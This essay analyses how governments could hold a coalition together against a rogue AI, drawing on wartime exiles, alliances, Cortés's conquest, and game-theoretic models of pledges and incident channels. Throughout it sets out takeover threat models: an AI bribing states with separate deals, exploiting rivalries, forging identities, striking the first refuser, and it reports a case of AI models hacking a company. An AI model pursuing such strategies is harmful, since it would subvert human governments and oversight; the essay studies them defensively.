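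France had no such plan, and its ministers had weeks to argue. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted the army to surrender and the government to carry on the war from abroad, as the Dutch had done. General Weygand, the army's commander, considered this an insult to the army's honour, and Pétain said that leaving would be desertion. Reynaud resigned on 16 June, and Pétain asked for an armistice.

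Charles de Gaulle then claimed from London to speak for the true France, which The New York Review of Books calls a "magnificent imposture". He had been a junior minister for less than two weeks, and Vichy had a much better legal claim to govern. The United States kept an ambassador at Vichy until 1942. A lawful government that stays and collaborates makes it harder for anyone abroad to keep the country in the coalition.

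Even when a government collaborates with an occupier, a single official can sometimes save part of the country's contribution to the resistance. Denmark's envoy in Washington, Henrik Kauffmann, signed an agreement in April 1941 that let the United States build bases in Greenland. His government disowned the agreement and dismissed him, but the Americans kept treating him as Denmark's representative.

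Exile does less for the people left at home. Under the Dutch guidelines, civil servants were to leave their posts if staying did more harm than good, but they had to judge for themselves when that was. Many stayed, and the administration they kept running also served the occupier. A plan for responding to conquest by an AI could set clearer limits, such as forbidding engineers to connect new data centres to the power grid.

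A government driven into exile by an AI would need a refuge the AI couldn't easily reach, and a way to prove its identity despite forged voices and video. It would have to leave its data centres behind, but could help its allies disable them. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway, which was making heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. When American bombers attacked the plant that November and killed Norwegian civilians, Norway's government in exile protested that nobody had consulted it.

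## Rivals facing a common enemy

Many people hope that a threat to everyone would unite even bitter rivals. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that President Reagan asked him in Geneva in 1985 whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan promised the same. Neither leader seems to have considered that the aliens might offer one of them a separate deal, as a rogue AI could.

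### Balancing and bandwagoning

A state facing a dangerous power can balance by joining others against it, or bandwagon by joining it. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than against strength alone. A strong power is more threatening if it is nearby, has weapons suited to attack and seems to have aggressive aims. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found balancing much more common than bandwagoning.

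Walt expected a state to bandwagon, or side with the threatening power, if it was weak, had no allies within reach or thought it could satisfy that power. Most governments would be weak compared with an AI that could threaten the great powers. His Middle Eastern cases may also make balancing look easier than it would be against an AI, because those states could usually get help from Washington or Moscow.

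Randall Schweller objected in 1994 that Walt had considered only frightened states. Other states, he argued, bandwagon for profit, joining the stronger side to get a share of what it wins. Mussolini did this in June 1940, when he declared war on France after Germany had almost beaten it. Stronger allies might persuade a frightened government to hold out against an AI, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted the AI's technology. To hold out, that government would need a better offer or a reason to think the AI would lose.

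### How often coalitions formed too late

Most evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In 2007 William Wohlforth and eight colleagues examined eight cases from other parts of the world, spanning more than two thousand years, and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin each came to dominate their neighbours, who often left the resistance to others or recognised the danger too late. Where no state achieved such dominance, it was often because conquerors could not govern what they took or because new states joined the system from outside.

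Qin conquered its six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. They had formed alliances against it several times, but Qin broke these up with bribes and separate offers. Qi, the state furthest from Qin, stayed at peace while the other five fell. According to an ancient Chinese history, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister to advise against arming or helping the others. Qi then surrendered almost without a fight.

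Even in Europe, states could take a long time to unite against a stronger power. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo asked in 1996 why Napoleon's enemies were so slow to combine. Britain, Austria and Russia fought him in 1805, but Prussia stayed out and accepted the British king's territory of Hanover as a reward. Prussia fought him the next year without Austria. Russia allied with him in 1807, so it gave Austria no real help in 1809. Austria and Prussia both sent troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812. The four powers were not all at war with him at the same time until August 1813, after he had lost most of the invasion army.

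Rosecrance and Lo explained the delay largely as a problem of collective action. Whoever led the resistance would do most of the fighting, while Napoleon could reward states that stood aside and ruin those that resisted. His defeat in Russia made resistance safer and more likely to succeed. States threatened by a rogue AI might likewise unite after it suffered a serious setback, but they could not count on one in time.

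Jack Levy and William Thompson found in 2010 that European great powers tended to form alliances against very strong land powers but not against the strongest sea powers. A navy threatened their territory less than an army did, and a sea power could also benefit them through trade. A rogue AI that asked for electricity and computers might look more like a sea power than an invader, even if it was far more dangerous.

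### The alliance of June 1941

The alliance between Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States shows how much bitter rivals can achieve together. Winston Churchill had supported armed intervention against the Bolsheviks in 1919. But on the evening of 22 June 1941, hours after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he promised to help the Soviets. He told his private secretary that if Hitler invaded Hell, he would make "a favourable reference to the Devil" in Parliament. Harry Truman, then an American senator, suggested helping Germany or the Soviet Union, whichever was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other as possible.

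Help began within weeks. The first British convoy reached Archangel at the end of August. That month Britain and the Soviet Union also invaded neutral Iran, partly to open another supply route. On 1 October the Americans and British promised 400 aircraft and 500 tanks a month until the following summer. The historian Alexander Hill estimates that British-supplied tanks made up 30 to 40 per cent of the medium and heavy tanks defending Moscow in early December.

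During the war, the United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion of goods, roughly a fifth of all its Lend-Lease aid. This included about 400,000 trucks and jeeps and 4.5 million tons of food. Britain sent more than 5,000 tanks, some of them built in Canada, and more than 7,000 aircraft. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army and lost about 27 million people.

The allies never came to trust one another. Stalin wanted a landing in France in 1942, but his partners did not land there until June 1944, and he suspected them of letting the Soviet Union take heavy losses. The Americans and British hid their atomic bomb project from him, but his spies stole its secrets. In May 1945 the United States abruptly cut its shipments to the Soviet Union, and Churchill asked his planners to study a surprise attack on Soviet forces in Europe. The planners thought it had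 little chance of quick success.

Cooperation could survive so much suspicion because each ally gained from the others' efforts, whatever their motives were. Trucks helped the Soviet army as soon as they arrived, and German losses in the east made Britain safer. The allies also fought mostly on separate fronts and didn't have to share their secrets. Countries allied against a rogue AI could share vaccines and spare parts in the same way. Finding every copy of the AI would be harder, because governments would need to let rivals inspect their most sensitive computers.

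The threat from Germany was not enough to unite the Soviet Union and the United States against it. The Soviet Union supplied Germany for almost two years while Germany conquered much of Europe, and stopped only when Germany invaded. The United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. A rogue AI could avoid provoking such an alliance by continuing to treat some of the great powers well.

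### Tlaxcala's choice

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, the Aztec empire ruled or collected tribute from much of the region. The Totonacs on the coast were the first to join him. He encouraged them to arrest the empire's tribute collectors, then secretly freed two of the prisoners and sent them to the emperor, Moctezuma, with a friendly message. The Totonacs had now rebelled and needed Cortés's protection, while Moctezuma still had some reason to negotiate.

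The Aztecs had surrounded Tlaxcala, an independent state, and cut it off from salt and cotton. Tlaxcala attacked the Spaniards in September, lost many men in about two weeks of fighting, and made peace. Cortés reported to his king that the Tlaxcalans and Moctezuma's envoys each warned him not to trust the other. Their quarrel pleased him, and he encouraged both sides.

Tlaxcala's most important choice came the following summer. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, on the night of 30 June 1520, killing hundreds of Spaniards and many more of their allies. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could probably have destroyed them. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards. A young Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl, wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused.

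The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to side with Cortés. The Aztecs had been their enemies for generations, and nothing would have stopped them from renewing the war once the Spaniards were gone. This was a commitment problem between two targets rather than between a target and its coercer. The Tlaxcalans also knew what Aztec domination would be like but knew little about the power behind Cortés. They later claimed that he had promised them land, freedom from tribute and a share of the spoils.

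Smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including the new Aztec emperor. Texcoco, one of the empire's founding partners, split over who should rule it, and much of it joined Cortés. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in May 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, perhaps many more. Xicotencatl left the campaign, and Cortés had him hanged. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August.

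The Tlaxcalans did better from the alliance than most other peoples in Mexico. They kept their own council and much of their land, and Spain did not assign them to individual conquerors. But they became subjects of the Spanish king, lost their religion and had to provide labour and tribute. Huejotzingo, another ally, wrote to the king in 1560 to complain that it faced ruinous tribute even though it had helped the Spaniards willingly. Epidemics killed most of the population of central Mexico during the sixteenth century, and no alliance could have prevented them.

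The historian Matthew Restall points out that the Tlaxcalans regarded the conquest as largely their own victory. They didn't see themselves and the Aztecs as one people facing a foreign invader, and their decision to help Cortés in 1520 looks worse if we assume they did. They expected his defeat to leave the Aztecs, their worst enemy, stronger, and that was enough reason to save him. Governments today do have an idea of humanity as a whole, but a government could still expect a victory over an AI to strengthen its worst enemy.

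### Cortés as a precedent for AI takeover

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited the conquests by Cortés, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean as precedents for an AI takeover. Each began with a small force that had better technology and experience but was far too weak to fight the whole region. Kokotajlo argued that an AI might therefore take over without first controlling much of the world's economy or having an overwhelming technological lead. It could exploit existing conflicts and make other people's armies do most of the fighting.

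One objection is that disease did more than Spanish cunning to defeat the Aztecs and the Incas. This is partly right, but disease does not explain Albuquerque's success, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. A rogue AI might also be able to deliberately cause an epidemic.

Choosing three famous successes also makes conquest look easier than it was. They show that a small force can win, but not how often it does. Pánfilo de Narváez, by contrast, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived.

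The conquistadors could get reinforcements from overseas. Cortés gained most of an army that Narváez had brought to Mexico to arrest him, and ships kept bringing horses and gunpowder. A rogue AI would have no country behind it, though it could replace lost copies of itself if it had enough computers. Its targets would also know much more than Cortés's did, because many officials have now heard warnings about AI takeover, while Moctezuma had never heard of Spain.

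The behaviour of the local allies is the strongest part of the comparison because it doesn't depend on smallpox or gunpowder. They made a reasonable choice between an enemy they knew and a stranger whose aims they didn't understand. Kokotajlo's precedents support the claim that an AI could win such allies, but give less support to the claim that it would then control the world, since Spain took decades to conquer the rest of Mexico and relied on local rulers to govern it.

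### When a threat makes people cooperate

In a 2021 survey of research from biology, psychology, political science and economics, the economist Kris De Jaegher examined the common-enemy effect, in which people cooperate more when they face a shared threat. De Jaegher found that a greater threat can increase or reduce cooperation, depending on how the threat changes the value of each person's contribution.

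Suppose two rival states must both resist an AI to have any chance of success. Joining the resistance costs each of them 2, and defeat costs each of them 5. If they have an 80 per cent chance of winning together, joint resistance is worth 4 to each on average, so each should join if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A more harmful AI makes cooperation easier. If defeat would cost 10 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. But if the AI is also so strong that joint resistance has only a 15 per cent chance of success, resistance is worth 1.5, which is less than the cost of joining, so neither should join.

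Experiments have found that conflict with another group can make people more willing both to help and to punish others. In 1994 Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef had students in groups of three decide whether to give up money for their group. The students were almost twice as likely to do so when their group was competing with another, although the personal payoffs were the same. Ayelet Gneezy and Daniel Fessler ran experiments with elderly Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war in Lebanon. During the war, the participants were more willing to pay to punish others who treated them unfairly and to reward those who treated them well.

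In 1958, Robert Hamblin produced the opposite effect by changing the rules of a game while small groups were learning it, so that they could no longer succeed. Members helped one another less and criticised one another more. In a 1951 experiment by Alexander Mintz, each participant held a string tied to a cone inside a bottle that was filling with water. Only one cone could pass through the neck at a time. When Mintz offered individual rewards for keeping cones dry, people pulled at once and the neck often jammed. When he presented the task as a test of cooperation, they took turns.

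Arthur Stein reviewed the earlier research in 1976 and concluded that an outside conflict unites a group only if the group already has some unity and leaders who can organise a response. Its members must also face the threat equally and believe they can overcome it. A rogue AI could undermine the last two conditions by sparing some states and convincing the rest that resistance is hopeless. None of these experiments involved rival governments, but Stein's conditions fit the cases of 1941 and 1520 well.

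### The United States and China

The United States and China have begun to prepare for AI incidents without agreeing on much else. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI.

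President Xi visited Washington that week, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The leaders recalled their countries' alliance in the Second World War, according to a Chinese summary in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

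The agreement on AI had few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

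On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China should work together to reduce risks while continuing to compete. He expected the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

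Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held the planned November round of the dialogue. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and favoured at least minimum guardrails, though they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their public statements that day were further apart. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

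Xi's language does not prove that China would give up more than the United States to control AI. China also wants looser American chip controls and is building its own group of partners. In July it launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. A rogue AI could exploit that grievance by offering its technology to countries that feel excluded.

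Roytburg also describes how Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, used an open Chinese model to defend itself after OpenAI's models hacked it. Its chief executive said that his staff chose the Chinese model because safeguards on closed American models blocked them from using those for defence. However, this was a company's choice in an emergency and required no agreement between governments.

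In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. The record since September supports her view, since both governments accepted measures that required almost no sacrifice and neither gave up an important advantage.

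### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two countries have better reasons to cooperate than this suggests. They examine the race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. People who want the United States to win that race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating.

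If an AI project would give one state a decisive advantage, a rival has a reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that understand these dangers face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

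In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because a lone racer gains so little. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and if it were worth more than 10, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

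Fear of losing control may not stop a state from building superintelligence. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control or dominate the United States. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. It would hold back only if the second risk fell below 10 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman want a way to verify that neither state is building one.

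Their argument is convincing for governments that share their view of the dangers. A government confident of controlling its AI would value winning the race much more and could be in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's claim, quoted by ABC News, that "whoever wins with AI wins" suggests he may see it that way.

Once a rogue AI existed, the United States and China might agree more easily that it was dangerous, but it could also offer one of them a reward for betraying the other. Like Tlaxcala, they would have to consider who would be ahead after the common enemy's defeat. If destroying the AI meant shutting down most of the world's advanced computers, the country with more of them would lose more, and its rival might welcome that. They could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how to share the losses.

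### What an incident channel can do

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. President Johnson sent a brief message over the hotline between Washington and Moscow to tell the Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate. This helped to prevent them from mistaking the flight for an American attack.

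An AI incident channel could do the same if an AI escaped from one country and damaged another. Suppose an attack on China's power grid came from American computers, and China thought a deliberate attack and a rogue AI equally likely. Suppose also that the United States would send a warning in 80 per cent of cases where it had lost control of an AI, and a false warning in 40 per cent of cases where it had attacked on purpose. A warning would then raise China's estimate of the probability that a rogue AI was responsible from 50 to 67 per cent. If shared computer logs made lying harder and reduced false warnings to 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, a warning would raise that estimate to 89 per cent.

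A channel also changes how a government interprets silence. With the first set of numbers, the probability of a rogue AI falls to 25 per cent if no warning arrives. This gives an honest government a strong reason to report early, but inferring anything from silence is dangerous if that government hasn't noticed that its AI has escaped. The two countries could reduce that danger by agreeing that either may ask a question through the channel before drawing conclusions.

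A crisis channel is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Washington tends to see crisis communications as a way to prevent accidents, while Beijing has often cut them off to show displeasure. Regular tests and a duty to answer would help. So would separate equipment, because players in RAND's exercises feared that a rogue AI would compromise the existing lines to China.

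Officials on both sides would also hesitate to admit that they had lost control of an AI. They would be more willing if they had already reported minor incidents and seen that the other side did not take advantage. A low threshold for reporting would provide that practice, though too many trivial alerts could lead officials to ignore an important one.

A communication channel between the American and Chinese governments would help least against a private offer from the AI. A leader who wanted to accept the AI's terms would have no reason to report them, and the AI could promise better terms for keeping quiet. A leader who wanted to refuse could use the channel to tell the other government about the offer at once. That would help if each state preferred to resist as long as the other did (a stag hunt), but not if each preferred to accept whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma).

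## Commitments that hold a coalition together

A government has more reason to refuse a rogue AI's offer if earlier agreements with other states improve its prospects after refusing. Suppose five states face an AI, and at least four must resist to defeat it. A state that resists loses 3, whatever the outcome. If the AI is defeated, every state gains 10, including any that made a deal. If the AI wins, a state that made a deal gets 4, and one that resisted gets nothing to offset its loss.

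| Other states resisting | Payoff for resisting | Payoff for dealing |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | −3 | 4 |
| Three | 7 | 4 |
| Four | 7 | 10 |

A state that expects the coalition to fall short even with its help should make a separate deal with the AI. If exactly three others are resisting, it should join them, because its choice decides the outcome. If four others are resisting, it does better to let them win without its help.

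### Conditional promises

A state that fears being left alone can sign a promise to resist that takes effect only once enough others have signed. If too few sign, the promise binds nobody, so signing doesn't commit a state to resisting alone. NATO's founding treaty worked this way, taking effect only after a majority of its signatories, including seven named countries, had ratified it.

Choosing how many signatures the pledge should require is hard. If it takes effect with four, each state would like to be the one that doesn't sign, which gets 10 instead of 7. If it needs all five, no state can free-ride, but the AI can block it by offering a single state slightly more than 7.

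A promise also has to specify what its signatories must do. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary". The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that this leaves the form of assistance open. CEPA, a Washington research organisation, points out that members need not send troops. Unlike the Allied pledges of 1914 and 1942, Article 5 contains no pledge against a separate peace.

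NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies first had to determine that the attack had been "directed from abroad", according to a statement reproduced by Small Wars Journal. An attack on Washington by an AI running in a data centre in Virginia might not meet that condition.

The loose wording of NATO's treaty made it easier to sign, since American senators did not want other countries to commit the United States to a war. Much of NATO's credibility has instead come from members stationing troops on one another's territory, so that an attack would probably kill soldiers from several countries. Members of a coalition against an AI could similarly station engineers in one another's data centres, which would make it harder for a government to leave a data centre running in secret.

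In 2023, more than 40 governments in the US-led Counter Ransomware Initiative made a simpler promise, declaring that central government funds should not go to criminals who lock up computer files and demand money. The declaration has no penalties, and it doesn't stop companies from paying. The research company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by about a third in 2024, but the pledge probably explains little of the fall, since police also disrupted LockBit, one of the largest gangs, that year.

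Governments can keep a pledge not to pay ransomware gangs more easily than a pledge to resist an AI. A ministry that convinces gangs it will never pay may benefit even if other governments do pay, because the gangs can look for easier victims. Gangs also have little reason to punish a victim who won't pay, while an AI might attack the first government to refuse, as a warning to the rest.

### Sharing the loss of the state hit first

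Suppose four states are resisting a rogue AI that can strike one of them for a loss of 10. Each state gets 4 if it deals with the AI, or 7 if it refuses and isn't struck. A state that expects to be the target should deal, because refusing would leave it with −3. If the four agree beforehand to split the loss through a compensation fund, each loses 2.5 and keeps 4.5, which is still better than dealing. The AI then gains nothing by announcing whom it will strike first. The fund would help much less against a pathogen, because money can't replace people as it can a power station.

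The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), is the closest existing law to a pact of this kind. It lets the EU retaliate, for example with trade restrictions, when a foreign country uses economic pressure to change a decision by the EU or one of its members. The immediate reason for it was China's pressure on Lithuania in 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office. The regulation allows the EU to pass on to injured companies any compensation it obtains from the coercer. Companies would therefore have to wait until the coercer had paid, which is too late to affect a government's decision about whether to hold out. The European Commission plans to present a separate solidarity mechanism in December 2026 for members under pressure.

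The EU has found it difficult to start the procedure. A qualified majority of member governments must first agree that coercion is taking place, and the law asks them to try to decide within eight weeks. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, examined 27 episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries directly targeted or particularly exposed never made up the required majority. The broadest case involved seven countries, but 15 were needed, and 12 members do not appear in the data. Whether the EU risks retaliation on behalf of the affected countries therefore depends on governments with little to lose from the coercion. The paper proposes that the Commission should determine whether coercion is taking place, while governments keep control over the response.

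The EU's anti-coercion instrument was nearly tested in January 2026. On 17 January President Trump announced extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, starting at 10 per cent in February and rising to 25 per cent in June. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to divide the EU, since only six of its members were targeted. Trump suspended the plan on 21 January, after talks with NATO's secretary general, according to the French Senate's *L’instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026). The possibility of European retaliation may have influenced him, but four days of public argument are not enough to show that it did.

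The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, written after the threat was withdrawn, called the law untested. In November, *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) still said the real question was whether members could agree to use it. Even if they did, the EU could use it against a rogue AI only if the AI acted through a government, because the law applies to acts by foreign countries and similar legal entities.

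### Penalties, and who will impose them

In the five-state example, the fifth state gains 3 by leaving the fighting to the others, so a penalty of more than 3 would give it reason to join. The coalition could penalize a defector by refusing to trade with it or share vaccines. The AI could respond by offering the defector more. Israel in effect did this with Egypt, which accepted ten years' suspension from the Arab League in return for Sinai.

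Penalties also hurt the states that impose them, so each would rather the others imposed them. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* models this problem for NATO members deciding whether to enforce the alliance's rules against the United States. The enforcers share the harm equally, and a member that keeps quiet loses more reputation as more allies enforce. Suppose upholding the rule is worth 4 to a member and the total harm to the enforcers is 12. Keeping quiet is worth 1, minus 0.2 for each ally that enforces. If two others enforce, joining is worth 0 and keeping quiet is worth 0.6. If three others enforce, joining is worth 1 and keeping quiet is worth 0.4. A member therefore does better by joining only if at least three others enforce, and enforcement will collapse if members expect fewer.

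The model may make enforcement look easier than it is, because it assumes that a member that keeps quiet gets no benefit from the rule its allies uphold. If that member also got the 4, then in a ten-country alliance it would keep quiet even if all nine others enforced the rule, since keeping quiet would be worth 3.2 to it and joining only 2.8. There would then be no critical number of enforcers at which joining became worthwhile.

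In the 3,604 games that eight AI models played for the same paper, NATO was a single player, so the games could not show how many members must enforce a rule. The researchers tested the idea indirectly by instructing the model that played Russia to act as a spoiler. They expected this to increase escalation, but in the English games 16.1 per cent of choices were escalatory with the spoiler and 22.2 per cent without it. Legal framing had a larger effect. Prompts that presented American coercion as a real possibility raised escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, while prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future kept it at 10.9 per cent.

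These results measure how language models respond to prompts, and no people played the game for comparison. The researchers also classified 1,160 of the 3,615 archived game files as the output of a mock program, and were unsure about another 270. The main tests rely on the English games, which include 317 of the mock files. These serious flaws in the data make the games even weaker evidence about governments, but the arithmetic of the critical number doesn't depend on the games.

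### Equal terms, one negotiator and open offers

An equal-terms clause makes bribes more expensive. Suppose the AI offers one of four resisting states 8 to leave. If that state has to split any payment equally with its partners, it keeps only 2, so the AI would have to offer more than 28 to beat the 7 the state gets from victory. But the clause is hard to enforce once a state has left, and a state can't share an exemption from attack the way it can share money.

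Such a clause can also prevent a settlement, as Argentina's debt dispute shows. After Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001, it promised creditors who accepted reduced payments that they would also get any better terms it voluntarily offered to those who refused. American courts later ordered it to pay the holdouts in full. Argentina argued that doing so could trigger the promise, and it defaulted again in July 2014. It settled with most of the holdouts in 2016, after the clause had expired.

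A single negotiator prevents the AI from offering different terms to each state. During the Brexit talks, the EU's other 27 members ruled out separate withdrawal talks with Britain, and Michel Barnier negotiated for all of them and briefed them regularly. They stayed united throughout, but together they were much stronger than Britain, and they faced no threat of violence. A rogue AI could concentrate its threats and bribes on a single negotiator, so the coalition would need a team whose members watched one another.

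States can also agree to tell one another about every private offer. This would expose an AI that falsely told each government that the others had already given in. But if one state reveals an offer too generous to refuse, its partners may take fright and rush to settle. Disclosure is safer if the coalition has a fund that can match the offer.

### Dawson's Field

Several governments tried joint bargaining in September 1970, when the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked airliners and took three of them to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan. The hijackers held about 300 people and offered to trade them by nationality. Switzerland and West Germany could each recover their citizens by releasing three Palestinian prisoners. Britain could do the same by releasing Leila Khaled, whom it had arrested after she tried to hijack an Israeli airliner. The hijackers would keep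 Israelis and dual American-Israeli citizens until Israel also released prisoners.

The Swiss government was ready to accept within a day, and West Germany was inclined to follow. American and British diplomats persuaded them to wait. The four governments and Israel then coordinated their response in Bern and negotiated through the Red Cross, insisting that prisoners would go free only if every hostage did.

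This position nearly collapsed because Israel would not promise to release anyone and the other governments feared their citizens would die as a result. A senior British official warned Washington how bad it would look if Britons were killed because of American and Israeli stubbornness. By 12 September the hijackers had let most of the hostages go and blown up the empty aircraft, but they kept more than 50 people. Jordan's army attacked the Palestinian groups a few days later. By the end of the month all the hostages were free, and Britain, Switzerland and West Germany released their seven prisoners.

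The governments formed a coalition to bargain together and eventually ransomed the hostages. Their unity probably kept the Israeli and American hostages from being left until last. But the Jordanian army's attack may have done as much to end the crisis, and the ransom may have encouraged later hijackings. The governments had more than three weeks and a trusted intermediary, and the hijackers could not harm whole countries.

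### Plans for an AI emergency

Governments have begun to plan for a loss of control over AI, but mostly for how to detect and contain it. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments had no common framework for such incidents and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Without an agreed threshold, a promise to act in an emergency may fail because each government can claim that the emergency has not started.

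*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to large-scale cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with a government-backed AI model. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun. They also hesitated to act against a developer their own state had funded. No AI had escaped control or made anyone an offer in the scenario. Talks would probably be slower still if some of the governments had private offers from a rogue AI to consider.

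China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September tell AI companies how to prevent, respond to and recover from four levels of incident. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, consider preparedness for catastrophic risks underdeveloped. The plans are also domestic, so they can help China shut down an AI on its own territory but don't assure other governments that China will do so.

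Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes further, describing steps as drastic as shutting down national power grids. He leaves geopolitics out of his framework but acknowledges that responding to an AI established in several countries would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. No government has publicly promised to refuse a separate deal with a rogue AI, and nothing made public about the new American-Chinese channel requires either side to report an offer.

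Governments could draft such a promise now and sign it later. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI crises and cites a plan to phase out certain refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016. A draft agreement on resisting a rogue AI could settle who would negotiate, how quickly states must report the AI's offers and how they would share losses. The AI could probably read the draft, so the draft should not reveal how much damage would make the coalition give up.

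### Leaving room for a joint settlement

A pact that forbids all bargaining could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the AI becomes so strong that the five states have only a 30 per cent chance of defeating it together. Resistance is then worth nothing to each state on average, because the expected gain of 3 (30 per cent of 10) only offsets the 3 it loses by resisting. If the AI offers all five a joint settlement worth 5 each, they could accept it under a pact that bans only separate deals, but not under one that bans every deal. The EU's anti-coercion law leaves room for a settlement because it directs the Commission to seek an early and just one before retaliating.

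An exception for joint settlements weakens the pact. The AI would have another reason to exaggerate its strength, and members might contribute less to the fighting if they expected talks. They would still have to decide whether to trust the AI to keep a bargain with all of them. These are good reasons to make a settlement hard to approve, but not to forbid one when the alternative is probable defeat.

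The rule for approving a settlement matters as much as the exception. If a settlement needs unanimous consent, the AI can bribe one state to block it while the others grow weaker. If a majority can approve it, they may give away a small member's territory, as Britain and France did with Czechoslovakia's. The pact could require a large majority, plus the consent of any state that would lose land, people or infrastructure. That state could still block a settlement that would save the rest, so the others would need to offer it compensation or refuge.
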